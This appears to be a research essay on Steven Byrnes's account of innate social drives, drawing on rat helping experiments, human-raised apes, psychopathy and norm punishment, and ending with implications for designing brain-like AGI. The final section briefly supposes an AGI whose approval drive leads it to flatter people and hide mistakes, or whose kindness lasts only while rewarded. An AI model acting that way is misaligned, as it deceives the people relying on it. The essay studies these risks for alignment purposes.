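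A hunter meets someone who needs help. *A* is 0.5, and *P* is 5 for anyone he pleases. *F* is 0.4 for members of his band and −0.2 for strangers. Giving directions reduces his reward by 0.5 units, and giving away a meal reduces it by 3. With a simple world model, he thinks only of the person in front of him, so helping a band member is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 5, or 1. With a richer one, he also realises that three of the person's relatives will be pleased when they hear about it. If he regards them the same way as the person, this multiplies the reward by four.

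| What changes | Helping a band member | Helping a stranger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | −0.5 | He gives directions to band members only |
| World model only | 4.0 | −2.0 | He also feeds band members, and is keener to avoid helping strangers |
| *F* for strangers only, from −0.2 to 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | He gives directions to anyone and meals to nobody |
| Both | 4.0 | 4.0 | He gives directions and meals to anyone |

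The richer world model makes the hunter more generous to those he already likes, but it also gives him more reasons not to help strangers. Changing the one weight changes whom he helps without making him more generous. If cooperation with strangers is what is new in humans, a larger cortex would not be enough to produce it in this example.

That conclusion has two exceptions. First, suppose three members of the hunter's band would be pleased to hear that he had helped a stranger. Their approval adds 3 to the −2 in the second row, so he gives the stranger directions. An old drive can therefore make people kind to strangers, provided their friends already want them to be. Second, learning can change the weight. Byrnes suggests that people come to regard someone as a friend partly because good things happen in that person's company. A hunter who found that strangers brought useful goods might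 come to like strangers without any genetic change.

### Rats that free or feed other rats

Experiments with rats provide good evidence that experience can change which others an animal helps. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, put a white rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a tube that opened only from the outside. Over 12 daily sessions, 10 of 12 rats learned to free strangers of their own strain, but only 4 of 16 learned to free strangers of an unfamiliar black-and-white strain. After living with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, 8 of 12 white rats freed strangers of that strain.

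The team also had mothers of the black-and-white strain raise white pups from birth. When the pups grew up, 5 of 8 freed black-and-white strangers, but only 1 of 8 freed strangers of their own strain. In terms of the toy calculation, living with one animal seems to raise *F* for every animal that resembles it.

The rats may have opened the door for company rather than out of concern for the trapped animal, because the freed rat stayed in the arena in those experiments. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, put a divider between the two rats so they could not meet after the release. Five of eight rats still freed a cagemate and four of eight freed a stranger of another strain, while none of eight learned to open an empty tube. The groups are too small to show that strain made no difference, and only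 the rats with trapped cagemates became faster over the sessions. The divider was clear and perforated, so the rats still had some social contact.

Ruzal also found that suppressing activity in the nucleus accumbens made rats less friendly but did not stop them from freeing others. This is evidence that rats don't free others only for company, and that the desire for company and the motive to free others seem to depend on partly different circuits.

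A more basic objection is that the trapped rats may not have needed help. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) found that rats they had repeatedly locked in a tube still spent more time in and near it than chance would predict. They also cite an experiment in which rats pressed a lever to get back into a tube that had held them for ten minutes. In another, rats trapped in a much smaller cylinder were clearly distressed, and the free rats avoided them.

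Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, trained rats to open a tube's door and found that they then opened it more often and sooner when the tube held a cagemate than when it was empty. But if being trapped in the tube does not distress rats, releasing a cagemate is poor evidence of compassion.

The results for food are also mixed. Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015), in *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, let rats choose between food for themselves alone and food for both themselves and a partner. The rats chose to feed both more often than chance, and more often when the partner was a rat rather than a toy. *Exploring rodent prosociality* points out that this choice also let a rat eat in company. Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, found no altruistic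 sharing in a different test based on choices between sugar pellets and time with a familiar rat. Rats do seem to remember favours, as *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing* describes rats that gave more food to partners that had earlier helped them get some.

Byrnes thinks rodents could plausibly have his circuit, but he does not think it is needed to explain the results of these experiments. For example, rats might squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats might find that squeak innately rewarding. The experiments fit the idea that an old drive can acquire new targets, but none tested whether a rat wants another rat's good opinion.

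### Apes raised by people

If human motives came only from human experience, an ape raised in a human family should acquire many of them. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua obeyed better than the boy and kissed people to make up after misbehaving, so she evidently cared about something close to disapproval. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, from infancy in the 1940s and 1950s. When Viki sorted photographs of people and animals, she put her own picture with the people.

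Apes raised by humans still had an ape's cortex. If one of them never taught or gossiped, it may have lacked the motive, or it may have been unable to form the necessary concepts.

Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people at an American research centre, helps to separate social motives from understanding. When Sue Savage-Rumbaugh tested him on 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, he carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Yet requests made up about 96% of what he expressed with symbols and gestures. Human toddlers often name or point at things just to show them to someone. Kanzi understood enough to do this too but seldom did, which suggests that he was less motivated to. His keepers may also have rewarded requests more than comments, which could explain some of the difference.

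Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello reported a similar gap in 2006. They had an adult suddenly stop partway through a joint game or task. Every child, at 18 to 24 months, tried at least once to get the adult to start again. Three young human-raised chimpanzees never tried, and they showed no interest in games that had no goal beyond playing together. In a separate experiment, human-raised chimpanzees did hand a carer things she was reaching for. Chimpanzees seemed willing to help with someone else's goal, but not interested in doing something together for its own sake. However, the joint-activity study tested only three chimpanzees, and their partner was a human adult.

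### Understanding without concern

Some people with normal intelligence care very little about others. Byrnes suggests that many of them have unusually low arousal. If arousal multiplies the circuit's output, their compassion and wish for approval would both be weak, but their hunger would be normal because it doesn't depend on arousal in the same way. In the toy calculation, lowering *A* from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the reward for helping a band member from 4.0 to 0.8, so the hunter no longer gives away meals even though he still knows who would be pleased.

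Brain scans give some support to the idea that people normally register others' feelings without effort. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed offenders with psychopathy, a condition marked by lack of remorse and concern, films of hands touching affectionately or hurting each other. Brain areas involved in feeling touch and emotion responded less in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders apparently could simulate other people's feelings but usually did not. This fits Byrnes's proposal that the process is automatic, though it does not show that the fault lies below the cortex.

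Damage to the cortex can have a similar effect. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before the age of 16 months. Both had normal basic intellectual abilities but stole, lied and showed little remorse. These cases are compatible with Byrnes's account, which places the predictor that responds to others' feelings in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. The damage might have disconnected an intact drive from what it should respond to, so a lack of concern does not show which subsystem is at fault.

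### How approval could lead to punishment

Approval reward explains fairly easily why people follow norms. If Ana's friends admire honesty, being honest makes them think well of her. One of Byrnes's readers objected that approval reward does not explain why people began to punish others for breaking norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and nobody could have learned to see it that way before anyone punished. Sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

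In reply, Byrnes proposed two steps. First, people come into conflict for ordinary selfish reasons. For example, two sisters want different dinners and their parents will buy only one, so the sisters get in each other's way, start to treat each other as enemies and become angry. Second, everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that anger at someone usually means disliking what that person did. A woman who wants to impress a friend who values honesty can then do so by getting angry at a liar.

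This reply gives probably the best example of an old drive and a richer world model producing a new behaviour. The behaviour requires anger at rivals, which chimpanzees also have, and the ability to predict what an onlooker will conclude. But Byrnes says he has not worked out how a conflict turns someone into an enemy. His account implies that people punish more when others are watching. In experiments that Robert Kurzban and colleagues published in 2007, people spent more money punishing selfish players when others would know about it.

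*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes instead that approval gains its value through learning. A happy parent tends to bring food and warmth and an angry one brings loud, unpleasant noise, so a child comes to value the parent's approval for itself. The first norms could have arisen in group hunting, perhaps 1.8 million years ago. Everyone at the kill was armed and could see who took too much, so parents had good reason to scold a greedy child before other hunters punished the child more harshly.

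Byrnes thinks the wish to be liked is innate. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* points out that children crave admiration from an early age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. The wish also seems to exist in every culture, though its strength varies greatly between people and it may be almost absent in some psychopaths.

These observations do not rule out learning. Children everywhere have carers whose moods matter to them, so a universal wish for approval could come from universal experience. The variation could reflect differences in how readily people learn, or in how their carers treated them. A stronger argument for Byrnes's view is that a learned desire should fade when its object stops predicting reward, yet many adults still want approval that brings them nothing else. But approval from friends, employers and partners often still brings practical benefits, which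 might be enough to maintain the desire in general.

Learning can at least affect whose happiness people value. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose joy had coincided with their own rewards, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. Byrnes could explain this as a change in that person's friend-or-enemy status, but the result fits equally well with the view that the value is entirely learned.

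### Heyes and Tomasello

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives learning an even larger role. According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, she thinks only small changes to an ape-like mind were needed. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes these changes as a "genetic starter kit" of greater tolerance of others, more attention to and interest in them, and stronger associative learning and self-control. Children then build abilities such as teaching, which Heyes calls cognitive gadgets, out of old parts by watching and interacting with people who already have them.

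Heyes's view partly fits both answers. Tolerance and interest in others could come from changed drives, while associative learning and self-control could come from a larger or altered cortex. She rejects a drive or mechanism specifically for teaching or norms. *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018) argues that people learn even to catch one another's feelings. Byrnes also thinks that the predictors behind transient empathetic simulation have to learn, but he adds an innate circuit that turns their output into reward.

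A common objection to Heyes is that useful gadgets should eventually have become innate. If every child has to learn norms, selection should favour genes that make the learning quicker, until it needs hardly any experience. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* calls this plausible but says nobody has shown that it happened. Passing norms on socially may have taken so little effort that making them innate would have brought little benefit.

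Tomasello thinks that humans evolved something more specific, a distinctive motive to share goals and attention with others, together with the mental skills to do so. He calls this shared intentionality. He notes that babies begin to point around their first birthday, often just to get an adult to look at something with them. Apes that live with people learn to point too, but nearly always to get something.

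Of the three views, Tomasello's best explains Kanzi's lack of comments and why the chimpanzees did not try to restart a game. Heyes can reply that babies spend their first year playing games with adults who respond eagerly to every shared look. But the human-raised apes had much of this experience too. If upbringing were the main difference, they should have shown more interest in sharing attention than they did. The evidence therefore favours some innate change in social motivation over none. It does not show how specific that change was, because the apes could have lacked the general interest in people that Heyes includes in her starter kit.

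A motive to share attention might also come from Byrnes's circuit. If shared attention coincides with eye contact and a friend's pleasure, a baby would learn to seek it. A stronger response to eye contact, or more arousal in friendly company, could make a human baby want shared attention, which chimpanzees largely ignore. That would be a change in the strength of an old drive, but the baby would still need a cortex able to recognise that two people are attending to the same thing.

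### Consequences for brain-like AGI

Byrnes wants to understand human social drives partly so that engineers can adapt them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises his plan to work out the innate drives behind people's social and moral intuitions, edit them and install the result in an AGI. How much engineers could learn from rodents depends on whether new human social motives come from old drives combined with a larger world model, or from changes in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

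The mouse neurons that respond to isolation show how a need for company can build up and then subside, and engineers could write a similar rule into an AGI's reward function. But an AGI with that drive alone would want people nearby whether or not they liked being there. The mouse circuit also depends heavily on touch, so a system without a body would need a substitute. Engineers can't yet copy a circuit for compassion, because nobody has found the friend-or-enemy cells in any species.

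Byrnes suggests that researchers look for the innate face detector and then examine each place it sends signals. He expects a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain within years and thinks a human one could come before AGI. Even a perfect mouse diagram would leave out any changes that occurred in the human lineage, including changes in strength that might be what makes people care about strangers.

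Copying the human drives faithfully would also cause problems. *Social drives 1* notes that sympathy reward makes people want to relieve suffering, but also to look away from it, because both stop the unpleasant feeling. Sympathy reward can also make people worry about teddy bears, or tempt them to drug an unhappy person against their wishes. Approval reward restrains some of this but encourages flattery and hiding mistakes. Engineers could remove spite by fixing the friend-or-enemy signal at "friend", but Byrnes worries that an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in others, because its predictors would learn about feelings from the AGI's own.

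Making the learning system larger would not supply the missing drives. If *F* is zero for everyone in the toy calculation, the reward for helping stays at zero however many pleased relatives the hunter can imagine. An AGI without these drives could understand people extremely well, and it might treat them kindly while kindness brought it some other reward, but on Byrnes's account the habit would fade once that reward stopped. This argument applies to systems that get their motives from reward. A language model that learns by predicting human writing can pick up kind or cruel patterns of behaviour from the text itself, so judging its behaviour requires other evidence.

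If Heyes is right, children learn to value approval because they need the food, warmth and comfort that approving adults provide, and engineers would have to plan an AGI's upbringing as part of its design. An AGI that needed nothing from its trainers would have less reason to value their approval, so engineers would also have to give it some need that people could meet. If Tomasello is right, the motive to share goals and attention evolved after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees and bonobos. Engineers might then learn from mouse circuits how to make an AGI want company, but they would need research on people to learn how to make it want to share goals and attention.
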